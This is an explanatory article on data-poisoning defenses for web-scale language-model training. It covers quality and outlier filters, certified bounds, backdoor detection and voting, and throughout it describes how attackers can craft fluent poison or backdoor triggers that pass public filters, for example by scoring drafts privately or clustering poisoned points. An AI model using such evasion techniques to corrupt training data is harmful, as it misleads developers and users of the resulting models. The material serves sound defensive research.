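# Statistical quality filters and data crafted to evade them in web-scale training corpora

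## How web data is filtered and what counts as an outlier

Developers of large language models train them mostly on text from the public web. They usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages maintained by a nonprofit organisation. Much of the archive is useless for training, including navigation menus, error messages, spam and repeated copies of the same press release. Developers therefore run it through a *curation pipeline*, a fixed sequence of steps that extract the text, filter it by language, rules and quality, and remove duplicates. The resulting training corpus can contain trillions of words, too many for any team to read.

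Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to get data into a web-scale corpus. *Poison* is training data that someone plants to change how the resulting model behaves. Web pages go through a filtering pipeline before training, but developers built it to save computing time and raise benchmark scores. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that the filters score whole documents and were not designed to detect hostile insertions. Whether a filter stops poison anyway depends on what it measures.

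### From crawl to corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models, describes the Dolma 3 web pipeline in enough detail to follow a single page through it. Suppose the page is a hobbyist's article on bicycle repair with a few reader comments.

The program Resiliparse first strips the HTML code and tries to keep the main text. Common Crawl stores pages as the server sent them, without running scripts, so advertisements that load by script leave no text. Reader comments generally remain, as Graf and colleagues confirmed on their own test site. The document that every later filter scores can therefore contain text by several people, including some the site's owner doesn't know.

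The pipeline then checks each document's web address against a blocklist of spam and adult sites. It drops documents that are too short, too long, too full of symbols or too repetitive, or that contain stock spam phrases. It uses a small classifier to identify the language, keeps only English documents, and applies a final set of rules to individual sentences. Together these steps cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

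The next step removed duplicates in three passes. The first compared hashes (short fingerprints of the text) to find exact copies, and left 12.8 billion documents. The second used MinHash, a method for finding documents that share most of their wording, and left 9.8 billion. The third cut out repeated strings of 500 bytes or more, such as page footers. About 96% of the original documents have now been removed, but the bicycle article remains.

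Last, one classifier assigns the article to one of 24 topics and another gives it a quality score, which places it in one of 20 tiers within its topic. The developers decide how often to sample each tier. In one example schedule, they drop the bottom 40% of documents and include each of the top 5% seven times. This repetition gives well-written articles more weight in training, but it would do the same for a poisoned article that scored well.

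Most public pipelines follow a similar plan. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on a newer pipeline, calls the core design of existing ones largely homogeneous. The table compares four pipelines, all of which identify the language and remove duplicates. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the first three to test them, and those rows follow their account in *Anti-AI in the Wild*.

| Pipeline | Heuristic rules | Perplexity filter | Learned quality classifier |
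|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Its own line rules and a blocked-word list | No | No |
| FineWeb | Gopher rules, C4 rules and its own | No | Only in the FineWeb-Edu version |
| DCLM-baseline | Rules from the RefinedWeb corpus | No | Yes (fastText) |
| Dolma 3 | Close to DCLM's | None among its listed steps | Yes (fastText) |

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent exception to the common plan. Reflection AI parsed 245 billion pages with its own software, sorted the documents early into mathematics, code, science and general text, and fitted separate filters to each.

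### Rules about form

A *heuristic rule* is a fixed test of a text's surface form. Two old sets of rules are still widely used. The C4 rules, named after a corpus that Google researchers released in 2019, discard lines that lack closing punctuation and pages that contain a word from a blocklist. The Gopher rules, which DeepMind wrote for the web corpus behind its Gopher model, set limits on length, repetition and the share of symbols. They also require some common function words, such as "the" and "of", and at least one letter in most words. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes the Gopher rules as standard across modern pipelines, but it also cites Nemotron-CC, a corpus whose developers got more usable data by dropping such rules for text that a classifier had already selected.

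The rules take little compute and catch broken pages, but they also remove a good deal of legitimate text that has an unusual form. Reflection AI applied the standard Gopher-style rules to the technical web text it had chosen to keep, and found they would have removed 80–88% of it in each of three fields, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of one). Zhang and colleagues generated test pages from nineteenth-century scientific prose, and C4's blocked-word list rejected about half of them because the text discussed sexual selection.

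None of these tests depends on what a sentence claims. Text written in paragraphs, with complete sentences of ordinary length that end in full stops, will pass nearly all of them, even if the writer doesn't know the tests exist.

### Perplexity and the anomaly score

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a document *d* of *N* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(d)=\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right]^{-1/N}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

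where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token in view of the tokens before it. If the model gives every token one chance in fifty, the perplexity is 50. Random letters score far higher, and a phrase that repeats over and over scores low, because after a few rounds the model predicts it easily.

CCNet, a pipeline that Facebook researchers published in 2019, scored and ranked web pages by their perplexity under a small model trained on Wikipedia. Later developers adopted only parts of CCNet. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that uses CCNet's language classifier but filters for quality with Gopher-style rules and has no perplexity step. The computation required may be part of the reason. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) needed 216 GPU hours to filter 6 billion tokens by perplexity, and modern pools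 hold more than a thousand times as many tokens.

The version of perplexity filtering that Seo and colleagues describe is a plain case of an *outlier filter*, one that removes items lying far from the rest of the data by some measured distance or score. A small model scores every document, the developer finds the median score, and the documents farthest from the median on either side go. In general terms, let *s(d)* be any numerical score of a document and *M* the median of that score over the corpus. The *anomaly score* and the filter are then

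$$\delta(d)=|s(d)-M|,\qquad \text{keep } d \text{ if } \delta(d)\le\tau$$

where the threshold τ is the developer's choice. The set of all documents with δ(*d*) ≤ τ, including those that nobody has written yet, is the filter's *feasible set*. An attacker who wants to pass needs some document that lies in this set and also does harm.

Which documents count as outliers depends on the choice of *s*. Seo and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no language model. They count how common each token is in the corpus, then use a document's average log frequency as one score and the spread of its frequencies as another. The first picks out pages of blank lines or foreign scripts, and the second picks out lists of nouns without sentences. When they removed the most extreme tenth of a 600,000-document sample by average frequency, and separately by perplexity, only about half of the removed documents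 were the same.

An anomaly score measures how far a text is from most of the corpus, so what counts as an outlier also depends on the corpus. When the same researchers mixed Chinese articles into English text at 1% of its size, the filter marked nearly all of them as outliers. As the Chinese share grew, the filter began to accept them, although the articles were no different.

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a document, so poison that changes one word of a long text barely raises it. Suppose a well-written encyclopedic article of a thousand tokens about the Danube is correct except that it says the river flows into the Baltic Sea instead of the Black Sea, and the model gives "Baltic" a probability of 0.001 where it would have given "Black" 0.9. The logarithm of the probability falls by 6.8 at that token, or 0.0068 on average over the article, which raises a perplexity of 30 to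 30.2. Ordinary differences in style between two honest writers change perplexity many times more.

### Learned quality classifiers

The filter that has taken over much of the work is the *learned quality classifier*, a small model trained to score documents by their likeness to chosen good examples. (Collections of images with captions have their own counterpart, a score for how well the two match.) Many text pipelines use fastText, a program simple enough to write out in full. It gives each word a vector of numbers, and in *DataComp-LM* (2024), the project behind DCLM-baseline, each pair of neighbouring words gets one too. For a document whose words and pairs have the vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₘ, it computes

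$$h=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_j,\qquad q(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u\cdot h}},\qquad \text{keep } d \text{ if } q(d)\ge t$$

Here *h* is the average of the vectors, *u* is a list of weights learned in training, *q* is the estimated probability that the document belongs with the good examples, and *t* is the cutoff. Word order matters only within pairs of neighbouring words. Replacing "Black Sea" with "Baltic Sea" in a thousand-word article changes one word and two pairs out of roughly two thousand features, so the average hardly changes.

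The good examples used to train a quality classifier define what it treats as quality. For Dolma 3, these came from question-and-answer and chat datasets, including answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier instead grades pages from 0 to 5 for educational content. Developers use a classifier's scores to rank pages and set the cutoff according to how much text they need, so a page can pass without being rated "probably good". *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Allen Institute model, describes a threshold of about 0.033 on DCLM's classifier that kept 65.6% of the web text it was applied to.

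These rankings agree with one another less than the shared word "quality" suggests. Reflection AI tested both public classifiers on a small set of documents hand-picked to expose their failures, using a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.0. DCLM's classifier scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's scored 0.52. A classifier that Reflection AI trained on its own labels scored 0.91, but the test favours that classifier because the company also decided which documents were good.

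How developers choose their filters matters as well. To search for rules, Reflection AI had a language model grade a sample of documents and then measured the efficiency of each candidate filter *F* as

$$e(F)=\frac{\bar q_{\text{kept}}-\bar q_{\text{all}}}{r}$$

that is, the gain in average grade divided by *r*, the share of tokens removed. The formula makes good sense for a company that wants better text at the least loss of volume. It gives no credit for removing something rare and harmful. A few hundred poisoned pages among the 97 billion documents in that pool would alter neither the averages nor *r* by a visible amount, and if the pages read well, removing them would lower the average grade very slightly.

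### Unusual, good, and true

A document can be judged on whether it is unusual, whether it looks like good training data, and whether it is true and safe to learn from. Outlier filters test for the first, and *quality filters*, which include both heuristic rules and learned classifiers, test for the second. None of the pipelines in the table above tests for the third, except through blocklists of addresses and words, which are a crude substitute for checking safety.

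Three invented pages show how much the answers to these questions can differ for the same page. The first consists of four hundred strings of random letters and punctuation. The second is a village hall's page that correctly lists its opening hours, the caretaker's telephone number and past bookings. The third is the Danube article that puts the river's mouth in the wrong place. The entries below are expected results based on how each filter works, not measurements.

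| Filter | Random letters | Village hall | False Danube article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language classifier | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Heuristic rules | Removed | At risk: short lines, many digits, few full stops | Kept |
| Perplexity, by distance from the median | Far above, removed | Somewhat above, probably kept | Close to it, kept |
| Learned quality classifier | Bottom of the ranking | Low | High |
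| Duplicate removal | Kept, since nothing matches it | Kept, perhaps without its template text | Kept |

The filters are very good at distinguishing the first page from the other two, which is what they were designed to do. But in every row the false article does at least as well as the honest page, and in some it does better.

Zhang and colleagues collected text from a deployed service that feeds fluent, deliberately faulty pages to AI crawlers. Human auditors found at least one defect in about 70% of the text they checked. Yet the collected text had a lower median perplexity than released FineWeb text (31 versus 42), and the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored it slightly higher. The pipelines removed a good part of it, though the share varied widely between them. This was mostly because one Gopher rule filters out text formatted like technical documentation, and the same rule removed genuine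 documentation at an even higher rate.

### What an attacker wants and knows

People who poison training data have different aims, which limit what they can write. Some want to degrade the model, so that it answers badly in general or on certain subjects. The crudest way is to publish gibberish, but filters remove gibberish best, so a careful saboteur would write fluent errors instead. Others want to plant a belief, for example that one brand of car is more reliable than another. They have the most freedom, because any wording that carries the claim will do. A third aim is to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. These attackers have less freedom, because the trigger has to recur with the unwanted response across the poisoned documents, and a rare string used as a trigger will raise the perplexity of a short text.

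Attackers also differ in what they know. Someone who knows nothing about the pipeline can write ordinary prose with a false claim, and it may well pass because no filter tested the claim. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker shapes the data to pass the defender's filter. The attacker might have only the public tools that developers tend to use, or might know the exact filter, with its weights and thresholds, and could then search the feasible set directly for the most damaging point. The two kinds of data call for different remedies, because a better outlier score might stop an adaptive attack but would do nothing about a false claim in ordinary prose.

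Graf and colleagues assume the middle level of knowledge. Their attacker has no access to anyone's training system and cannot choose which pages a crawler visits, but can run any publicly available filtering software. This is a modest assumption, because the Allen Institute has published Dolma 3's quality classifier, topic classifier and duplicate-removal tool, and the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers are also free to download. A classifier with fixed weights gives the same text the same score wherever it runs. An attacker can therefore score a thousand drafts privately with little effort and publish only those that pass, and the developer has no record of the failed attempts.

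An attacker can only partly test a document against the filters in advance, because duplicate removal and any cutoff set at a percentile or by distance from a median depend on what else is in the crawl. The attacker has to estimate these effects from released corpora, which is feasible for open pipelines. For a private pipeline, the attacker can only use a public filter as a stand-in. This is reasonable because pipelines are designed similarly, but Reflection AI's quality labels agree only weakly with the public classifiers, which is a reason to doubt that the stand-in is accurate.

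Being able to test text against a filter does not guarantee that revisions will help it pass. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false claims as reader comments, run them through the Dolma 3 filters on simulated pages, and revise them based on the results. The share that survived did not rise significantly over successive rounds. One likely reason is that a comment is a small part of its document, so most of the words a classifier averages come from the page's owner.

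## What theory says an outlier filter can guarantee

An attacker who can run a filter privately knows which drafts will pass. How much harm an accepted draft can do is a separate question, and researchers have answers to it only for settings much simpler than web text. In those settings each training item is a point in *d* dimensions, meaning a list of *d* numbers such as pixel brightnesses or word counts. The developer trains on whatever falls inside the filter's feasible set, *F*. If *D*<sub>c</sub> is the clean data and the attacker can add *m* points, the worst case is

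$$\max_{D_p\subseteq F,\ |D_p|=m}\ \text{harm}\big(\text{model trained on } D_c\cup D_p\big)$$

In this expression, the filter only limits where the poison can lie. That is enough against accidental junk, because nobody chose its location and most of it falls outside *F*. Against an adaptive attacker, a guarantee has to hold for the worst point the filter accepts, however well the filter performs on typical bad data.

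### A distance filter in ten thousand dimensions

Suppose a developer only wants to know the average of the data. The clean data has 10,000 independent dimensions, each with mean zero and variance 1. The squared distance of a point from the centre is a sum of 10,000 terms that average 1, so a typical point lies about 100 from the centre. The distances vary little, and if the data is normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between 98.6 and 101.4.

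An attacker now adds poison that makes up 3% of the combined set, all of it at distance 100 in one shared direction. A distance filter can't separate it from the clean points, which are also about 100 away. Because the clean points lie in all directions, they cancel out in the average, and the poison moves the mean by 0.03 × 100 = 3. That is three standard deviations of the clean data along that direction.

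A share ε of poison produces a shift of ε√*d*, which grows with the number of dimensions, *d*. Keeping the shift below 1 requires ε below 1/√*d*, or 1% here. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives the same rate as the limit for naive outlier removal in general.

The poison is easy to find for anyone who looks along the right direction. The variance there is

$$0.97\times 1+0.03\times 0.97\times 100^2\approx 292$$

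where the first term is the spread of the clean points and the second comes from the gap between the two groups. Clean data alone would give 1. Suppose the developer requires the total variance to stay below 2 in every direction. Poison at distance *r* then has to satisfy 0.97 + 0.0291*r*² < 2, so it can sit only about 5.9 out, and it moves the mean by about 0.18. (The attacker can fill the other 9,999 dimensions with ordinary noise, so that these points also lie about 100 from the centre and don't look suspiciously close to it.)

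The variance check leaves some poisoned data in place but reduces the shift from poisoning by a factor of about 17. The remaining shift is close to √ε, regardless of the number of dimensions.

### Robust mean estimation and Sever

In practice the developer doesn't know which direction to check. *Robust mean estimation* finds it from the data. The version that Diakonikolas and colleagues build on computes the direction of greatest variance (the top singular vector of the centred data). If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would give, it stops and returns the mean. Otherwise it scores each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score, removes every point at or above the threshold, and starts again.

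In the example, the poisoned mean is 3.0, so each poisoned point scores (100 − 3)² = 9,409. Clean points score 10 on average and almost never more than 64. A random threshold between 0 and 9,409 exceeds 64 more than 99% of the time, and the filter then removes all of the poison and almost no clean data. When the two groups overlap more, the filter also removes some clean points. But a point's chance of removal is proportional to its score, and the poison must account for most of the total score whenever the variance is far above its clean level, so each round tends to remove more poison than clean data. If the procedure stops, the variance is small, and by the arithmetic above, any remaining poison can't have moved the mean far.

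*Sever* extends this idea from averages to trained models by filtering examples according to their gradients. A training example's gradient describes the direction and strength of its push on the model's parameters. Poisoned examples that change a model substantially need large gradients that point in roughly the same direction, which the variance check detects. The algorithm trains a model on all the data, computes every example's gradient at the trained model, and filters along the direction of greatest variance. It then retrains on the remaining examples and repeats the process until the filter removes nothing.

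Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure. They assume that the variance of the clean gradients is at most σ² in every direction, at every setting of the parameters, and that the clean sample represents the true distribution well. The attacker may inspect the data and replace any share ε of it. With probability at least 9/10, *Sever* then returns a model at which the slope of the true average loss is at most

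$$\gamma+O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

where γ is the imprecision of the training method itself. The dimension *d* does not appear. For a convex loss, whose graph is a single bowl, a small slope means that the model is close to the best one. A neural network's loss has many flat places, and some of them belong to poor models.

*Sever* worked well on a small text problem, a linear spam classifier that Diakonikolas and colleagues trained on 4,137 Enron emails. They generated the attacks with a method from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). With 1% poison, the worst error under *Sever* was 7.3%, compared with 13.4–20.5% under the simpler filters and 3% on clean data. With 3% poison, the error reached 13.5%. Some poisoned emails had zero gradient at first because the model classified them correctly, so the filter could detect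 them only after it had removed others. A third round of filtering brought the error on the difficult attacks down to 7.4% or less.

The assumption about σ is harder to accept for web text. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often has a few directions of very large variance. In a web corpus, differences between languages or between prose and computer code would plausibly produce such directions. Suppose the clean variance along one of them is 400 instead of 1. Placing the poison from the example in that direction raises the variance to 679. A check set at twice the clean level would accept this, even though the mean still moves by 3.0.

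Scale is the other difficulty. *Sever* needs one gradient per training example, so a model with a billion parameters and a hundred million documents would produce a table of 10¹⁷ numbers. The sample size in the theorem also grows at least in proportion to *d*/ε. For a billion parameters and 1% poison, that is roughly 100 billion documents, before any constants. Fewer may be enough, but the proof does not cover the sizes that developers use.

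### Certificates for a chosen filter

The results above concern a particular algorithm. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, started instead from a filter that a developer already has and asked how bad the worst attack on it could be. The developer has *n* clean examples, and the attacker, who knows the data and the filter, adds ε*n* more. The developer discards everything outside *F* and fits a model with parameters θ to the rest. Write ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) for the loss on an example *x* with label *y*, a number that is never negative and is large when the model gets the example wrong. Then define

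$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The first term is the average loss on the clean data. The second is the extra loss if the attacker puts all the poison at the accepted point where the model's loss is highest. Training minimises the combined loss on clean and poisoned data, so that loss can't exceed the smallest value of *U*. The loss on the clean data alone can't exceed it either, because the poison's share can't be negative. The smallest value of *U* therefore limits the average clean loss under every attack inside *F*, including attacks that nobody has thought of.

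The upper bound depends on two approximations: that performance on the clean training data matches performance on new data, and that the filter doesn't discard clean examples that matter.

Steinhardt and colleagues compute the ceiling with a loop that also collects poison for an attack. Each pass finds the point with the highest loss under the current model, among those the filter accepts, then adjusts the model to better fit the clean data and that point. For a convex loss and a filter that the poison can't alter, the loss this attack causes approaches the ceiling as the dataset grows, so the developer learns both the limit and how close an attacker can get to it.

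A pair of filters has been tested on linear classifiers. The *sphere* filter removes points too far from the average of their own class. The *slab* filter measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, so it catches an example labelled as one class that lies far towards the other. The fixed version of the filters uses the true class averages, which no developer knows in practice, while the other version estimates them from the poisoned data.

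| Dataset | Examples and dimensions | Poison added | Worst error found, fixed filter | Certified ceiling, fixed filter | Worst error found, estimated filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 and 784 | 30% | At most 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1,800 and 2,048 | 30% | At most 4% | 10% | 22% |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 25,000 and 89,527 | 3% | 23%, from 12% | Loose, well above the attack | Not tested |

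The image datasets resist attack because their two classes lie far apart compared with the width of the slab, so a mislabelled point that passes the filter can't shift the classifier much. The film reviews have nearly 90,000 word dimensions, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. These extra dimensions enlarge the feasible set without separating the classes, so the attacker has many more points to choose from. Web text probably resembles the reviews more than the images. Most of it also has no class labels, so the slab filter has no direct counterpart there.

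The last column shows what happens when poison can alter the filter. The attacker concentrates points where they shift the estimated class average, which tilts the slab so that it accepts points the fixed one would have rejected. In a web pipeline, a classifier with frozen weights is a fixed filter, while a cutoff measured from the corpus median is an estimated one. The danger to an estimated cutoff is smaller than the results at 30% poison suggest, because the image datasets stayed safe at 5% or less, and a few hundred pages can't move the median of billions. But they might move the median of a small slice that a developer filters separately, such as a language with few web pages.

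These results do not provide a certificate for a language model, because the upper bound holds only for convex losses and computing it requires a clean dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues present the bound as a way to compare filters during design, and suggest filtering text with a language model as a possible extension.

### Average damage and hidden damage

These guarantees all bound an average over ordinary inputs. A backdoor does its harm on rare ones. If a share *p* of inputs contains the trigger, the overall error is

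$$E=(1-p)\,E_{\text{ordinary}}+p\,E_{\text{triggered}}$$

Suppose a certificate caps *E* at 7% and the trigger appears in one input in 10,000. A model that fails on every triggered input adds only 0.01 percentage points to *E*, so *E* can easily stay within the cap. If the attacker uses a trigger that no ordinary input contains, *p* is zero and the certificate places no limit on the triggered error.

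Attackers also have good reason to avoid changing a model's average performance. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) include unchanged performance on ordinary inputs in their definition of a successful backdoor. A backdoor that meets that definition will usually satisfy any reasonable bound on average damage.

The variance check has the same gap. If one document in a million lies at distance 100 in a shared direction of the earlier example, the variance in that direction rises by 0.01 and the mean moves by 0.0001, so the check is correct that the mean is safe. The calculation doesn't show whether so small a share can plant a backdoor, which has to be tested by experiment. *Spectral signatures*, a detector built for backdoors, runs a similar check on a network's internal representations, and it works only if the poison stands out in them.

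### Whether a trigger differs from a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a better score alone would not solve the problem. They define a *feature* as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears, so the presence of a trigger is also a feature. They conclude that, without assumptions about what natural data looks like, nothing in a dataset distinguishes a planted pattern from a natural one.

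They support this with examples. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. The trained model then became more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Cats with hats are rare but possible, so it's unclear why a detector should flag them. Some triggers work without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

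Examples don't prove a general impossibility, and Khaddaj and colleagues state no theorem for this step, but a short argument establishes the core of the claim. Suppose the same dataset could have arisen in two ways. In one, some people photographed their cats in hats, and in the other, an attacker made the pictures. A detector that receives only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

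This argument depends on both histories being plausible. A developer who knows when pages appeared, who controls the sites, or how often a phrase occurred in older crawls may be able to rule one of them out. Many actual backdoors are also far less natural than a cat in a hat. A meaningless string that always precedes the same odd response is suspicious on quite weak assumptions about honest text. The conclusion that survives is narrower than "backdoors are undetectable". Every detector relies on some assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences this way:

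| What the defence assumes | How an attack can get around it |
|---|---|
| Poison and clean data separate inside a trained network | Poison designed to blend in there |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | A natural object, such as the hat |
| Poison does not help accuracy on clean data | Poisoned examples with correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | No special trick needed, since useful rare features already break the assumption |

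One could object that intent doesn't matter, because a tennis ball that controls a classifier is a fault whoever caused it. Khaddaj and colleagues take this line in their own defence, which assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with a feature when the training set contains *k* such examples. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

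$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

The model doesn't respond to the trigger as the attacker wants before poisoning but does afterwards, so its output must rise steeply somewhere in between. A natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better backdoor, so the developer should worry about it first.

The defence worked against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. After it removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in one case), accuracy on triggered images was 83–85%, up from as little as 11%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. However, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each experiment to measure feature strength.

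One experiment also showed a weakness in the assumption. With 5% poison, the models had fully learned the trigger from a random half of the data, so further examples changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% samples restored the signal. The steep rise must occur at some sample size, but a defender who doesn't know the amount of poison can't tell which size to use.

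Removing strong features has another drawback in text, because many of them are legitimate. For example, the name of a medicine may reliably precede a standard safety warning, and a model should learn that association. To a filter that measures only strength, the association could look much like a trigger and its response.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) contains formal results on undetectability for a malicious trainer who builds a backdoor into the model and keeps a secret key that activates it. These results don't address an attacker who can only publish web pages, since that attacker lacks that kind of control over training.

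### Voting instead of filtering

A developer can also give up on identifying poison and limit how much influence any one item has. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into *k* partitions with a hash function, which assigns each item by its content alone. They train a separate classifier on each partition, and the classifiers vote on every input. An added or removed item changes one partition and so at most one vote. If the winning answer has *n*<sub>A</sub> votes and the runner-up has *n*<sub>B</sub>, the result can't change under fewer than about

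$$\frac{n_A-n_B}{2}$$

insertions and deletions, with a small correction for ties. A vote of 40 to 10 among 50 classifiers survives 14 or 15 changes, whatever the poison looks like.

This certificate applies to a single input, so it can cover one that contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) states that the trigger must not already work on models trained without poison. The method would therefore protect against a planted hat but not the natural tennis ball. It is a good reply to Khaddaj and colleagues because it does not need to identify which items are poison.

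The cost is accuracy, since each classifier learns from only 1/*k* of the data. Levine and Feizi report these results, where the tolerated number is the one that at least half of the test images withstand with a correct answer:

| Dataset | Partitions | Changes tolerated | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 digits) | 1,200 | 448 | 77.0% | 95.9% |
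| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 49.5% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 9 | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 35.2% | 55.7% |

Classifiers can learn digits from a few dozen examples, so the vote stays accurate with thousands of partitions. On CIFAR-10, even a few partitions leave each classifier short of data, and adding more makes the results in both columns worse. Khaddaj and colleagues object to voting because many useful features occur in only a few examples, which most partitions will not contain.

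### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture a limit on how much poisoned data any defence can tolerate. If even the most efficient learning method needs *n* clean examples to predict a given input accurately, then with *N* training examples, no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Intuitively, if more than one example in *n* is poisoned, any sample large enough to learn from probably contains poison.

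They prove this for three simplified classification problems and support it with a more general argument. Suppose two worlds call for different answers, and let δ be the *total variation distance* between them, which measures how much their data distributions differ. Telling the worlds apart takes at least about 1/δ examples. An attacker can make a training set of N examples from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing δ*N examples on average. If δ is 0.001, a learner needs on the order of a thousand examples, and altering 0.1% of the training set defeats every method. This result quantifies the indistinguishability that Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate with hats.

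One of the proved cases suggests why rare facts are vulnerable. In it, the learner can only memorise the answers to *m* unrelated inputs, which takes about *m* examples. The lethal dose is therefore about *N*/*m*, the average number of times each input appears. By analogy, a handful of contrary pages might overturn a fact that appears on five web pages, however large the rest of the corpus is. The analogy is loose, because a language model can use related text to judge what is likely.

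If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. Partitions of about *n* examples each give *N*/*n* votes, and the number of tolerated changes is a fixed fraction of that. Better learning methods therefore give better protection. Wang and colleagues trained their classifiers on altered copies of the images, which roughly doubled the tolerated poison on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a traffic-sign dataset, at similar accuracy.

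The attacker in the conjecture is more powerful than a web poisoner, with knowledge of the clean distribution and the ability to delete examples. The conjecture also treats each test input separately. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that this can overestimate the damage to overall accuracy, because poison that causes an error on one input may not affect another.

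### The cost for a language model

Training several networks to vote can take less time than training one full-sized network. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as they added partitions. On 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures, sixteen of these networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. However, the sixteen took 78–119 seconds to classify the test set, depending on the batch size, while the single network took about 14.

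Both teams tested only image classifiers, so the requirements for a language model have to be estimated. A vote among *k* models can tolerate at most *k*/2 changes, even when all of them agree, so a developer would need at least 1,000 models to withstand 500 poisoned documents. Each would train on 10 billion tokens from a corpus of 10 trillion. If the models were limited to the combined size of one 100-billion-parameter model, each could have 100 million parameters. They would be a poor substitute for the large model, because a vote can't supply knowledge or skills that most of the models lack. If each model were kept at full size, training would take about the same amount of computation, since each would use a thousandth of the data, but generating each word would take a thousand times as much.

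Voting is also awkward for generated text. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a sentence can continue acceptably in many ways, so even models trained on clean data would split their votes and leave small margins. A certificate for one word also assumes that the words before it stay the same, and changing a single word can change all the text after it.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether the certificate counts documents or websites. An attacker who can publish 500 pages can often publish 5,000, so a developer could assign whole websites to partitions instead of single documents. The certificate would then count sites, which are more expensive to acquire. This would help against someone who owns a few domains, but much less against someone who posts comments on thousands of other people's sites.

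## Experiments with attacks fitted to the detector

A certificate puts an upper bound on the harm from data a filter would accept, but an attacker still has to find the data that does the most harm. In 2018, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* showed that finding such data was practical for small text classifiers. Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang built poison that passed five common outlier filters at once and raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. In later research on backdoors, one group found a trace that poison leaves inside trained networks and others built better detectors for it, but attackers then learned to make the trace much fainter.

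### Five outlier filters

Koh and colleagues worked mainly with datasets of two classes, such as spam and genuine email. The attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the clean data and chooses both the content and the label of each point. The defender fits a filter to the combined data, removes the most anomalous 5% of each class, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data, the test set and the training method, but has to prepare for any of these filters:

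| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Distance | Points far from the average of their own class |
| Slab | Points far from their class average along the line between the two class averages |
| Training loss | Points that a model trained on all the data, poison included, fits badly |
| SVD (singular value decomposition) | Points with a large component outside the few directions that account for most of the data |
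| Nearest neighbours | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

All five filters assume that poison resembling the clean data can't change the model much, so harmful poison should look unusual. A few added points can affect some filters more than others, because a nearest-neighbour score depends on five points while a class average depends on thousands. Koh and colleagues used a different method to evade each kind of filter.

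### Poison in a cluster

An attacker can evade a filter that a few points can sway by placing the poisoned points close together. Suppose the fifth-nearest neighbour of a genuine email is typically 10 units away. A single poisoned email 40 units from everything else would be removed by the nearest-neighbour filter. But poison equal to 3% of the spam dataset is 124 emails. If they all lie in almost the same place, each has a fifth-nearest neighbour at a distance close to zero, so the filter rates them as more normal than the genuine mail.

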